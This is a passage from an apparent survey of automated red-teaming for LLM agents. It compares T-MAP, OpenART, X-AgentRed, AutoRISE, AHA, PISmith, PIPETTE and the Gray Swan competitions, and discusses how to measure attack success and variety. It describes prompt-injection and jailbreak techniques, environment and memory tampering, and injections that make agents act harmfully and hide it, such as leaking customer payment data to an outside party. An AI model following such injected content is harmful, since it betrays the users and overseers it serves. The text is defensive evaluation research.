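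T-MAP's results without the graph allow a rough check on whether feedback from a cell's own runs and a strong parent work better together. Compared with repeated sampling, the feedback added 5.6 points and a strong parent added 22.5. If those gains were independent, using both would give about 38%, but T-MAP without its graph reached 45.7%. Good parents may therefore be more useful when the attacker has information about why they worked. The comparison is only rough because the methods analyse failures differently and the ablation appears to come from separate runs.

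### OpenART: changing the agent's surroundings

T-MAP changes only what the user asks for, while OpenART, a test bed from August 2026, lets the attacker change what the agent finds while it works. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 10,513 scenarios, each with a harmless task, a simulated workplace and a hidden safety rule that a program checks. The task and the rule stay fixed during the search, but the attacker may change eight parts of the environment: workspace files, instructions, skills, tools, servers that connect the agent to other services, recent memory, the current plan and long-term memory.

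Some failures depend on such changes more than on persuasive wording. For example, an agent may make a safe plan that refers to a file, then do something unsafe by following that plan after the file has changed. In a sample of 10,000 runs, a median of 37 actions separated the agent's first use of altered material from its first unsafe output.

OpenART's search method builds an attack from changes that depend on one another. A model maps out subgoals, such as making a tool available, and the search chooses a path through them. The system then makes the changes and runs the agent. An archive stores the strongest attack of each type, and later rounds mutate and recombine what it holds. To learn which changes are useful, the search updates an estimated value for each one:

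Q(s, e) ← (1 − α)Q(s, e) + α[aδ + γV(s′)]

Q(s, e) is the value of making change e when the subgoals in s are already in place. δ is the increase in the best score so far, and a is the share of that increase credited to this change. V(s′) is the estimated value of the situation that follows, α sets how fast Q changes, and γ discounts later rewards. If a path of three changes raises the best score from 0.4 to 0.7, the search divides the 0.3 increase among the three changes.

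Chen and colleagues removed parts of this system while keeping the attack budget the same. The target agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and an attack counted only if both the program and a model judge recorded success.

| Version | Attack success rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| Credit only at the end of each path | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| No archive | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| Workspace changes only | 92.5% | 7.5% |
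| Instruction changes only | 81.6% | 18.4% |

Restricting the attacker to instructions lowered the success rate by 13.1 points, far more than removing the archive or delaying credit did. But the full search was so close to 100% that these differences look small in percentage points. Removing the archive raised the failure rate from 5.3% to 9.2%, an increase of almost three quarters. The same ablation on Claude Opus 4.8, where the full search succeeded only 59.2% of the time, would make it easier to see what each part adds.

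Delayed credit may also have done little harm because the formula's V term partly makes up for it. Over repeated updates, the term passes value from later changes back to earlier ones, so the search can still learn that an early step was useful. Sharing credit also doesn't help until an attack first raises the score.

### When the scenario is the limit

If the two searches covered the same scenarios, the full search succeeded on at least 13.1% of scenarios that the instruction-only search could not break. A frozen pool of instruction attacks would contain no working candidate for those scenarios. An evaluator would blame weak generation. Ranking the existing attacks would not help, and asking the attacker for better-worded instructions might not either, because it may need to write somewhere other than the instructions.

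The advantage of changing the environment grew with task complexity. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and sorted scenarios into five groups by the number of tool calls and by the length of the longest chain of dependent calls. The full search led by 1.8 to 2.7 points in the simplest groups and by 17.2 to 17.6 in the most complex. A longer task gives the attacker more places to intervene and more time for an early change to matter. Short test cases would therefore understate how much the choice of scenario matters.

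Most of the gain came from one part of the environment. Changing only workspace files reached 92.5%, and coordinating changes across all eight parts added only 2.2 points. Changing only the tools reached 71.4%, which is worse than changing only the instructions. Giving the attacker more places to attack helps mainly because it raises the chance that one of them is the right one.

More access to the environment also means a stronger adversary. An outsider might get a file into a shared workspace but would have more trouble rewriting an agent's long-term memory. The 13.1-point difference therefore reflects both better search and a broader threat model. The comparison also used a fixed budget, so it doesn't show how much of the difference a better instruction writer could recover. An evaluator could test this by giving the instruction-only search more attempts and a stronger attacker. If its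 coverage still levelled off well below the full search's, the limit would more likely be access to the environment.

*X-AgentRed* searches for the scenario itself. It tests whether an agent given a harmless request causes harm by combining services in an unsafe way. In one case, a user asked the agent to send the billing team a summary of a billing dispute. The agent gathered the customer's address, purchases and payment details and posted them to a Slack channel that an outside debt collector could read.

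To find such cases, a model lists what each tool needs before it can run, what it changes and what harm it could cause. A graph connects two tools when one can provide something the other needs. For example, a tool that creates a document connects to one that shares it. The graph has 914 tools from 30 services and 29,367 connections. The search starts from a tool that could cause a chosen harm and walks backwards at random through the graph. Another step turns the resulting chain of tools into a realistic request and environment.

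Across four target models, 19.2% of X-AgentRed's scenarios led to confirmed harm, compared with 10.5% for STAC and 2.7% for TRACE, two methods that rely more on a language model to propose the chain. X-AgentRed's agents also used 41.5% of the available tools, compared with 13.9% for STAC and 23.7% for TRACE. The study ran each configuration once and did not equalise the methods' effort, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. The judging rule has an even larger effect, since requiring only one of the two judges to find harm, instead of both, would raise X-AgentRed's average to about 43%.

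Most of X-AgentRed's success came from how it sampled scenarios, with a smaller contribution from feedback. Random walks through the graph led to harm 18.0% of the time, close to the overall rate of 19.2%. Swapping tools in chains that had already caused harm succeeded 27.7% of the time, while repairing stalled chains succeeded 15.5% of the time. The repairs started from failures, so they may still be useful despite their lower success rate. The swaps kept the steps responsible for the original harm, so some of their results may be variations on a known weakness.

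### AutoRISE: rewriting the attack program

AutoRISE (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, April 2026) changes the program that writes the attacks. It gives a coding agent, Claude Code, a Python file containing nine jailbreak techniques and the code that combines them. In each cycle, the agent reviews the previous results, proposes a reason for the change in score and edits the file. A separate program runs the new version for five minutes against chat models that have no tools, and three judges vote on each reply. AutoRISE keeps the edit if the score rises and otherwise restores the old version.

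The score is

S = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + category coverage + target coverage)

with every term between 0 and 1. An edit that lowers the success rate by 10 points loses 0.06, but it can still survive if novelty rises from 0.2 to 0.9, which adds 0.07. Novelty depends on how much the prompts differ from those of the last three cycles, so the same program would lose points for repeating itself.

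AutoRISE's published pseudocode compares each version with the previous cycle's score instead of the best score so far. The search restores the old program after a failed edit, but if AutoRISE follows the pseudocode literally, the next edit only has to beat the failed edit's lower score.

Gautam and colleagues tested the value of rewriting code by running three versions of the agent for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. One could change only numerical settings, another could also add prompt templates, and the third could change anything in the file. Their average success rates over the last 13 cycles were 46%, 64% and 79%, respectively. The unrestricted agent wrote code that blended techniques and chose among them based on the type of harm.

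All three versions used the same rule for keeping edits, so the test mainly shows the benefit of a wider search space and can't show whether the rule itself is good. Each version was also run only once, and the best single cycles of the template and unrestricted versions were almost equal, at 83% and 85%. The unrestricted agent's advantage was that it kept finding effective attacks after new templates had stopped helping.

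*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) also found that the search space matters more than the search method in ordinary programming and mathematics tasks. At least one of two simple methods matched or beat a specialised evolutionary system in every setting with the same budget. One method sampled programs independently, and the other showed the model some of its earlier working programs. T-MAP did beat repeated sampling by a wide margin with the same number of prompts, but it made extra model calls to analyse the results.

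*AgenticRed* evolves whole attack systems in a similar way. In each generation, GPT-5 writes several systems and the pipeline tests them on a small set of requests. The best one gets a fuller test and joins the archive that GPT-5 reads before the next generation. Against Llama-2-7B, the method found a system that succeeded on 96% of requests.

Its results depended heavily on the systems in its starting archive. When the researchers removed the stronger of the two hand-designed systems, progress stopped after the second generation. Replacing GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 as the designer also led to weaker systems. Either change could make the evolutionary search look ineffective, even though the selection rule stayed the same. The designs were also repetitive. In one series of ten generations, every system used attack templates and methods for mutating and combining prompts.

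### Do the winners work on new cases?

A search that keeps the highest-scoring attacks may keep some that work only on the cases it used. AutoRISE tested this by collecting 200 successful prompts and trying them on five models it had not attacked during the search. They succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, compared with 23.0% for the best existing set of jailbreak prompts.

Two models account for most of that lead. The prompts succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of a model used in the search, and 65% on Phi-4-mini. On Kimi-K2.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2, they averaged about 16%, only slightly better than existing sets. A second AutoRISE run, against the harder targets GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, produced prompts that averaged 31% on the same three models. Their average over all five models was 35.7%, lower than the first run's, so the choice of practice targets affected which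 models the attacks worked on as well as how often they worked.

AgenticRed's system, developed on small open models, succeeded on all the test requests against GPT-5.1 and 88% against GPT-5.2. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet it succeeded on 60%, fewer than the 67.9% for X-Teaming, an existing method. These rates aren't directly comparable with AutoRISE's, because AgenticRed transfers a search system that can query the new target and try again, while AutoRISE's test replayed fixed prompts.

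*Agent Hacks Agents* compared several methods on new cases with no second attempts. Each method first searched on one set of cases, then froze what it had learned and used it to write one attack for each held-out case. The study's own method, AHA, stores explanations of why attacks work. Before writing an attack, a model states the weakness it expects to exploit and what evidence would prove it wrong. An explanation enters the final set only after at least three confirmations, one of them a successful attack, and only if

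(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations in four tests give 0.67 and pass, while three in five give 0.57 and fail.

The table averages the held-out success rates over three models running in both Claude Code and Codex. AgentHazard tests direct misuse, AgentDyn tests indirect injection, and DTap tests both.

| Source of the attack | AgentHazard | AgentDyn | DTap | Average |
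|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-MAP's archive | 60.2% | 3.3% | 32.1% | 31.9% |
| AutoRISE's program | 54.1% | 6.3% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| AHA's explanations | 76.1% | 22.6% | 42.2% | 47.0% |
| The benchmarks' published attacks | 60.0% | 8.0% | 42.9% | 37.0% |

T-MAP beat AutoRISE on AgentHazard but lost to it on the other two benchmarks, so a team that chose between them using one benchmark could make the wrong choice for another. The published attacks did better on average than either method, but they had been written for these particular cases, and neither T-MAP nor AutoRISE was designed for indirect injection.

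Part of AHA's lead came from a stronger attacker model. AHA used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for its research, while most of the other methods searched with Qwen-3.7-Max. A control experiment, which left out AutoRISE, ran AHA with Qwen as well, against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code. AHA then tied the best competing method on AgentHazard, beat the best on DTap by one case out of 98, and kept a clear lead only on AgentDyn, 33.9% to 23.2%.

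Success during the search was a poor predictor of held-out success. Every ten rounds, a critic model reviews AHA's explanations for problems such as gaps in coverage and exploitation of the judge. In one AgentHazard setting, removing the critic lowered the success rate during the search only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but the held-out rate fell by 17.8 points. Judging the critic by search results alone would have missed most of its benefit in that setting. The 17.8-point drop was unusually large, as the average loss across the six combinations of benchmark and agent was about six points.

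Explanations can also fail to transfer. Those found on DTap worked on 53.7% of AgentHazard cases but only 7.7% of AgentDyn cases, where AHA's own explanations worked 20 to 25% of the time.

### Why one ablation can't assign the credit

The swap test needs a frozen pool, but an evolutionary search has no single pool to freeze, because each choice affects what the attacker writes next. Without its tool-call graph, T-MAP's attacker wrote weaker prompts, so fewer strong attacks entered the archive and later rounds had worse parents. The 12.7-point loss includes all these effects.

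Some components affect both generation and selection. OpenART's archive determines which attacks survive and also supplies the material for new ones, so removing it changes both stages. AHA's critic reviews old explanations, and its comments shape new ones. Rules for dividing credit within an attack don't separate the effects of the two stages. OpenART shares credit among the changes in a path, while Zhang and colleagues credited the last tool used before a success. Both rules help choose what to try next, but neither shows how the search would have gone with a different selector.

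A replay test can separate the stages for one round at a time:

1. Pause the search at several points and save the archive, the run records and any other memory.
2. At each point, have the same attacker write several new versions of every stored attack, and run them all.
3. Give each selector the saved state without the new results, and ask which attack it would have chosen to rewrite.
4. Compare how often the rewrites of its choice succeeded with the rates for a random choice and for the best possible choice.

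To test generation, the evaluator has different attackers rewrite the same stored attack. For T-MAP, rewriting each of the 64 stored attacks three times, always for the same destination cell, would take 192 runs, fewer than the 300 in a full search. Testing several destinations and pauses would take more runs, but the same results could be used to test any number of selectors.

Research on evolving ordinary programs already uses parts of this method. *TurboEvolve* (2026) kept the parent program, the other examples and the archive fixed when it compared writing several candidates in one model call with writing them in separate calls. It also gave every rule for allocating starting programs the same fixed pool. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) saved the source code and test environments from complete searches, so researchers could change one step without repeating the rest.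 It found that on mathematics problems, tuning the numbers in a single program from the middle of a run often matched or beat the final result, so much of what the later rounds seemed to contribute could have come from ordinary tuning.

The logs of a normal search aren't enough for the replay test, because they contain rewrites only of the attacks that the original selector chose. A new selector may prefer an attack that has no rewrites, so the second step has to cover every stored attack, or at least a random sample.

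Replaying single rounds also favours selectors that produce immediate gains. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that choosing parents by score alone can repeatedly exploit one line of descent. It instead groups similar attacks into "species" and preserves several species. Such a selector might do worse in the next round but better after fifty, once the leading line has stopped improving. To detect that, an evaluator would have to restart the search from the same saved state several times with each selector and test the final attacks on new cases.

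## Repeated and distinct attacks: PIPETTE and the public competitions

A search that preserves several "species" of attack may produce fewer successes than one that keeps rewriting its best attack. Counting successes would then wrongly favour the second search, even though many of its successful attacks may exploit the same weakness.

The total depends on how many tasks the attacker broke, how many working attacks it wrote for each task, and how many techniques it used. A technique here is a way of getting the agent to comply, such as faking a system message or claiming that the user's task is already finished. A developer who wants to fix an agent most needs to know the techniques, but can learn little about them from the total.

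### The larger collection trained the weaker agent

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a test of this problem by a team from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two trained attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks and saved every injection that worked. They then used reinforcement learning to retrain the model on each collection separately, and tried three new attacks on the retrained versions. The last row of the table gives the result for whichever new attack did best.

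| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks broken, of 560 | 385 (68.75%) | 187 (33.39%) |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Working attacks per broken task | 18.5 | 22.9 |
| Tasks hijacked after retraining, of 40 | 19 (47.5%) | 11 (27.5%) |

PISmith broke twice as many tasks as RL-Hammer, yet its collection produced the agent that was easier to hijack. RL-Hammer generated more attacks per broken task, so PISmith's larger total came from breaking more tasks. If repetition explains the result, PISmith must have generated similar attacks across different tasks.

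The researchers think it did. They attribute the result at least partly to mode collapse, which leaves the agent training on thousands of rewordings of a few attacks and still vulnerable to others. By their own measure, both collections added little that was new after the early part of training.

That explains why PISmith's extra attacks might add little, but not why the agent trained on them did worse. Two results that Damianakis and Psounis cite make the explanation more plausible. In one, adding to an agent's training attacks that clustered on two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. In the other, on jailbreaks, robustness to unseen attacks improved as a training set of fixed size covered more skills.

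The jailbreak result is better controlled. The PISmith and RL-Hammer collections differed in variety, but also in size, tasks covered and probably attack strength. A cleaner experiment would draw two equal-sized training sets from the same collection, one with few techniques and one with many.

The test was also small. The gap is eight tasks, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten if the two sets of results were independent. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so 47.5% does not estimate how often attacks would hijack the agent in ordinary use. Taking the worst of three attacks makes sense for security, since an adversary will use whatever works, but the highest of three noisy figures tends to be too high.

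The larger collection also produced the weaker agent in three of the four setups. If size made no difference, chance alone would produce that result in at least three of four setups about 31% of the time. The study is a good reason not to treat a collection's size as a measure of its quality, but it's weak evidence that a larger collection does harm.

### How attackers satisfy a measure of wording

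Both tools encourage variety, but only in wording. PISmith rewards randomness in the attacker's choice of words. Wen and colleagues, who developed RL-Hammer, tried rewarding attacks for differing from one another, but their results show that this can achieve little.

They trained attackers with several measures of similarity, three of which appear below. BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share. The embedding measure converts each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning and compares the lists. For the third, GPT-4o-mini rates how similar the attacks are. Lower scores mean more varied attacks.

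| Reward for variety | BLEU | Embedding | GPT-4o-mini | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Every attacker learned to do well on the measure used to reward it. The one trained on BLEU almost eliminated shared word sequences by changing capitalization and phrasing, but its attacks became slightly more alike in meaning. The one trained on embeddings put an unrelated question, such as one about socks in ancient civilizations, before the same core injection. This also lowered the similarity score assigned by GPT-4o-mini from 0.96 to 0.01. When Wen and colleagues read the attacks, however, they found the same underlying strategy throughout.

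Reinforcement learning will tend to favour trivial edits because they are the safest way to earn such a reward. An attacker can add a random question and keep the part of the attack that works, but if it tries a new technique, it may lose its reward for success.

Wording can also make one technique look like two. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a clustering of the 1,433 winning attacks from a competition that the cloud company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. One attack got an expense agent to accept a fake executive approval, and another got a supply agent to inflate an industrial order fiftyfold. The wording differed, but Lambda considers them the same rhetorical move. A team that tested each agent separately could count them as two discoveries.

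Wen and colleagues found that training runs started from different random seeds often settled on different strategies, although each run then kept repeating the same one. Several short runs might therefore yield more techniques than one long run with a variety reward, but the researchers didn't compare the two.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) proposes Attack Diversity Retention, a measure that could show when an attacker starts repeating itself. It compares the variety of the attacker's output with that of the same model before training. The design calls for a check every four rounds and a comparison of attacks of similar length, since padding alone can make two attacks look different.

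### Rewarding a new technique

The Waterloo team's own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique. Its attacker gets an extra reward only when an attack works and uses a technique the system hasn't found before, so rewording an earlier attack earns no bonus. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google similarly rewards Gemini 4's red-teaming system for new manipulation techniques instead of new wordings.

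PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether that action serves the user's request. Agents hardened by standard methods can instead learn to quit whenever they see suspicious data, which stops the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished.

On AgentDojo, standard injections succeeded on average in less than 0.5% of attempts against each of two small retrained models. Attackers that could rewrite an injection about 250 times succeeded on at most four of the 40 difficult tasks (10%) against any of the three models tested this way. Without an attack, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 63 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks (64.95%), up from 60 (61.86%). Because the gain is only three tasks, the safer claim is that retraining did not make the agent less useful.

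These figures reflect both the more varied attacks and the new check before each action. They don't show how much the technique reward contributed.

An attacker might also learn to game a technique reward by adding a superficial sign of a new technique, such as a made-up endorsement from a colleague, to an injection that already works. An evaluator can catch this by removing the addition and running the attack again. If the attack still succeeds, the attacker has probably not found a new technique.

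The number of techniques also depends on how they are classified. PIATLAS, the taxonomy that guides AutoPI, groups techniques into six classes and splits them into sub-techniques, so the same collection can look narrow or broad depending on which level is counted. Real attacks also mix techniques. The median hand-curated template in the PIATLAS research combined three techniques from two classes, and assigning such an attack to a single cluster hides part of what makes it work.

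### How clustering changes coverage and selection

Coverage at k counts tasks, whatever techniques broke them. Damianakis and Psounis add technique coverage, the share of techniques with at least one successful injection. They argue that robustness depends on the worst case. If R(c) is the agent's chance of surviving the best attack of class c, an evaluation that tries only a set S of all the classes C measures the left side of

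min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C

The two sides are equal only if S includes a class against which the agent is weakest. Otherwise the evaluation overstates the agent's robustness, no matter how many attacks it runs.

A search with a higher success rate can also find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. Damianakis and Psounis cite ASPIRE, a red-teaming system that counts unique vulnerabilities, each a combination of a consequence, a method and an environment. A search that only exploited known successes had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while one that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81.

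Without clustering, common techniques crowd out rare ones during selection. If a pool contains 100 working attacks, of which 90 use technique A, eight use B and two use C, and a developer has room for ten in a training set, a random draw will include B about 58% of the time and C only 19% of the time. Ranking the attacks by success rate could be worse, since ten rewordings of the best attack might take every place. Choosing one attack from each cluster first guarantees that all three techniques are included and leaves seven places for duplicates.

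The same rule can help a search with a limited number of queries. If one wording of a technique fails, other wordings often fail too, so it may be better to try a different cluster next. The benefit disappears if one technique works far more often than the rest, or if the evaluator needs only the strongest attack.

Clustering attacks by technique can also change whether generation or selection appears to be the bottleneck. If a pool has thousands of successes but they all use the same two techniques, generation is still the limit for anyone who wants variety. Selection is the limit if the pool contains twenty techniques and the selector keeps two.

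### The 2025 agent competition

Human red-teamers offer a check on automated attackers because they don't share the same training. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition against agents built on 22 frontier models, with a prize pool of $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

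Almost 2,000 people took part. The 44 scenarios included direct misuse and indirect injection, with goals such as getting a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's records. An AI judge gave the first verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts. Every model failed at least once on every target behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

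To make a benchmark, Zou and colleagues filtered the successful attacks with a stricter AI judge and sampled up to five for each pair of model and behaviour. This yielded 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 (22 models × 44 behaviours × 5), so almost every pair must have reached the limit. The limit prevents an easy model or scenario from dominating the benchmark, but all five attacks for a pair could still use the same technique.

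They then tried the selected attacks on 19 models. One attack per behaviour broke 20% to 60% of behaviours, and ten broke nearly all of them on most models. These attacks were already known to have succeeded, so the rates should be much higher than for new attempts. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition, so the selected attacks weren't merely suited to the original models.

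Attacks that succeeded against robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. Zou and colleagues suggest using transfer as a rough measure of an attack's strength. Transfer could also be used to select attacks, but this would favour attacks that work on all models, and many of those attacks may be copies of one template. One template in the competition, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded on 58% of behaviours for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% for Llama 3.3 70B.

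### A competition for hidden injections

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition with a harder goal. The injection had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep its final reply from revealing the action. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

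Dziemian and colleagues had removed only exact duplicates before counting. They compared the MD5 hashes of attacks on the same model and scenario. These short fingerprints change if a single character changes, so an attack that differed from another only by an extra comma counted as new.

People broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If the roughly 12,000 attempts against it had been spread evenly over those scenarios, and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, people would have broken it in about 30. Some scenarios were probably much easier than others, and people may have concentrated on the ones where they had already succeeded.

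For most models, successes rose roughly in line with attempts. This doesn't show that people found new weaknesses at a steady rate. Dziemian and colleagues link sharp rises on two models to the discovery of templates that worked in many scenarios.

To find such templates, they converted the successful attacks into embeddings, linked any pair with a similarity above 0.8, and kept groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all built on a fictional simulation with a fake control panel. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They count as 63 successes but are closer to one finding. One participant submitted all 63, and three of the other four groups also came from one person each.

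The five groups contain 117 attacks, a small share of the successes. But this method mostly finds near-copies, and two attacks can use the same strategy without resembling each other. It would probably miss the repetition that Wen and colleagues found behind the random questions, so the true number of repeated attacks is likely higher.

Dziemian and colleagues also sorted attempts by strategy. One model tagged each submission with up to eight strategies, a program grouped the tags into nearly 1,000 clusters, and another model and the researchers reduced these to 27. The average attempt used about four strategies. Success rates ranged from 1.6% to 4.3%, with the highest for fake reasoning. Because an attempt counts towards every strategy it uses, these rates can't identify which strategy made an attempt succeed. Participants who submitted many attempts with one favourite strategy also skewed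 the figures. The researchers left those attempts in because they saw no clearly correct way to remove them.

### Which winning attacks to keep

For their benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. Fewer attacks succeeded against robust models, so the benchmark includes 344 attacks found on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 found on Claude Opus 4.5.

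Those 44 attacks were the most widely effective, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks found on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models but never on Opus. An evaluator who wants a small set that works on many targets could therefore start with attacks that beat the most robust model, without running any new tests. A random choice from the benchmark would pick one of these attacks less than 2% of the time.

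The 44 attacks are a small sample, and participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may make transfer look easier than it is. Selecting by source doesn't ensure variety. A better benchmark might group the attacks by technique first, then prefer those from robust models within each group.

The mix of sources also affects a model's average score on the benchmark. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks (2.5%) succeeded against Opus. Each model's test included the attacks originally found on that model, and at least half of the 44 found on Opus worked again, so these made up about a third or more of its failures. A benchmark with more attacks found on robust models would make the same Opus model look weaker.

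### Comparing people with an automated attacker

OpenAI argues that human red-teaming can't supply enough attacks, or enough variety, to train a robust model. The competitions suggest that variety is harder to get. Prize money drew 1.8 million attempts in a month, but in the later competition the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

GPT-Red beat the human competitors on scenarios from this competition, but it may have missed some of their techniques, since an attacker can break more scenarios than another while using fewer techniques. To check, an evaluator could label both sets of successful attacks using the same list of techniques and look for those that only people used.

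The evaluator should then run the human attacks on the current target, since the developer may have fixed the weakness. If the attacks still work, the evaluator should give the automated attacker only a description of the missing technique. Success would mean that the attacker could already write such attacks but hadn't tried them, so a technique reward or better starting points might be enough. Failure would suggest that it needs training or a stronger model.

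Some evidence suggests that public test beds miss techniques that determined attackers use. Damianakis and Psounis report that the usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of the six PIATLAS classes. Obfuscation, social engineering and imitations of the conversation's structure were far more common in attacks on a live defence than in the curated collections. An automated attacker that starts from benchmark templates could miss the same techniques.

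A collection of winning human attacks also becomes outdated. *The Attacker Moves Second (2025)* criticises researchers for testing defences on fixed sets of known attacks, and a competition benchmark becomes such a set as soon as developers can train on it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the later competition, makes a similar point about adversaries who keep adapting in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environment but kept most of the attack text private, and aim to update the benchmark every quarter through new competitions.

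## Unreliable verdicts: repeated trials, random seeds and judges

Sorting successful attacks by technique helps only if the attacks succeeded. Some attacks work once by luck and fail when repeated. Others never work, but the judge records a success. Either error can make the wrong stage of a pipeline look like the bottleneck.

### The luckiest attack in the pool

Suppose an attacker writes 50 attacks that each work 10% of the time, and an evaluator tries each one five times. Each attack has an 8.15% chance of succeeding at least twice. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0815)^50, or 98.6%, so the top-scoring attack will almost always look at least 40% effective. About one time in three, some attack will succeed at least three times and look at least 60% effective.

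The top score averages about 47%, nearly five times the true rate. All 50 attacks are equally good, so a low recovered fraction here would wrongly suggest that the selector is weak.

The five trials used to select an attack can't also show how good it is, because the attack won by having lucky results. Fresh trials don't have this bias. An attack that works 10% of the time has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding eight or more times in 20 new trials. The evaluator should report only the new results, because averaging them with the old ones would keep some of the luck. Shi and colleagues' figures for the best Gemini trigger have the same bias, but testing each trigger on 500 examples limits it to a few points.

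Extra attempts can also make an attacker look better than it is. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent each of 160 requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, without any jailbreak. They used a high temperature, which makes a model's replies more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about as many attempts, although the two studies used different judges.

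### Trying each attack 50 times

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured how often each attack works. They call the expected success rate "discoverability" because an adversary with limited time is more likely to discover a weakness with an attack that works often. GPT-4o wrote 384 attacks on a simulated application, and the researchers ran each one 50 times, with a different random seed each time. Many attacks had success rates near zero, but another group worked much more often.

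Trying each attack only once can't show how much selection would help. The overall success rate is 10% if every attack works 10% of the time, and also if one attack in ten always works and the rest never do. Selection can't raise the success rate in the first case, but a perfect selector would succeed every time in the second.

Freenor and colleagues used the individual rates to improve the generator:

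1. They matched each attack with the one closest to it in meaning.
2. They kept the pairs whose success rates differed by more than a set threshold.
3. They showed these pairs to GPT-4o and asked for an addition to the attacker's instructions that would favour attacks like the better one in each pair.
4. They produced ten additions and kept the one that led to the highest average success rate.

Because the two attacks in a pair are similar, the few differences between them may explain why only one worked. Trying each attack only once would produce many false contrasts. If both attacks work 10% of the time, one will succeed and the other fail in 18% of comparisons. When Freenor and colleagues built the pairs from single tries, the attacker still improved, but by less.

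That comparison used unequal budgets, because measuring the individual rates took 50 times as many runs of the target. The attacker, target and judge were all GPT-4o, so the method may work differently with other models.

### Rechecking only the leaders

Repeating every attack leaves fewer runs for new ones, so an alternative is to try each candidate once and repeat only those that appear to work. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) uses this approach to attack Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's fixed question by giving a probability for each option. Jev is not a tool-using agent, but some agents use it for routine decisions and safety checks. The attack adds a short suffix to the content Jev reads and edits the suffix until the answer flips, for example from yes to no.

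Jev's probabilities vary between identical requests, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 on the attacked emails. A suffix that raises the probability of "no" to 0.47 on average would cross 0.5 about one time in five, and a search of up to 2,000 queries has many chances to find such a fluke. When a new best suffix flips the answer, the search therefore sends it three more times and accepts it only if the answer flips at least twice. It then shortens the suffix and repeats the check.

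If a suffix flips the answer with probability p, it passes one check with probability

3p² − 2p³

This is about 3% when p is 0.1 and 50% when p is 0.5, so the check removes most flukes but lets many borderline suffixes through. Across nine public datasets, the search confirmed flips on 58 of 180 documents. Liu and colleagues then queried each of these ten more times, and 50 of the 58 flipped at least six times. Counting only those 50 would lower the success rate from 32% to 28%.

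### One lucky seed

Luck affects whole searches as well as single attacks. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) used a search algorithm called Go-Explore to test GPT-4o-mini equipped with 12 tools. The algorithm keeps an archive of situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further.

The study reports 28 runs of 20 configurations, but only ten runs test the effect of the random seed. These ten compare two rules for deciding whether a situation is new, with five seeds for each rule. One rule uses only the names of the tools the agent used, while the other also uses the details of the calls and the user's messages. The table shows how many findings each run produced.

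| Seed | Tool names only | Full details |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Average without seed 42 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

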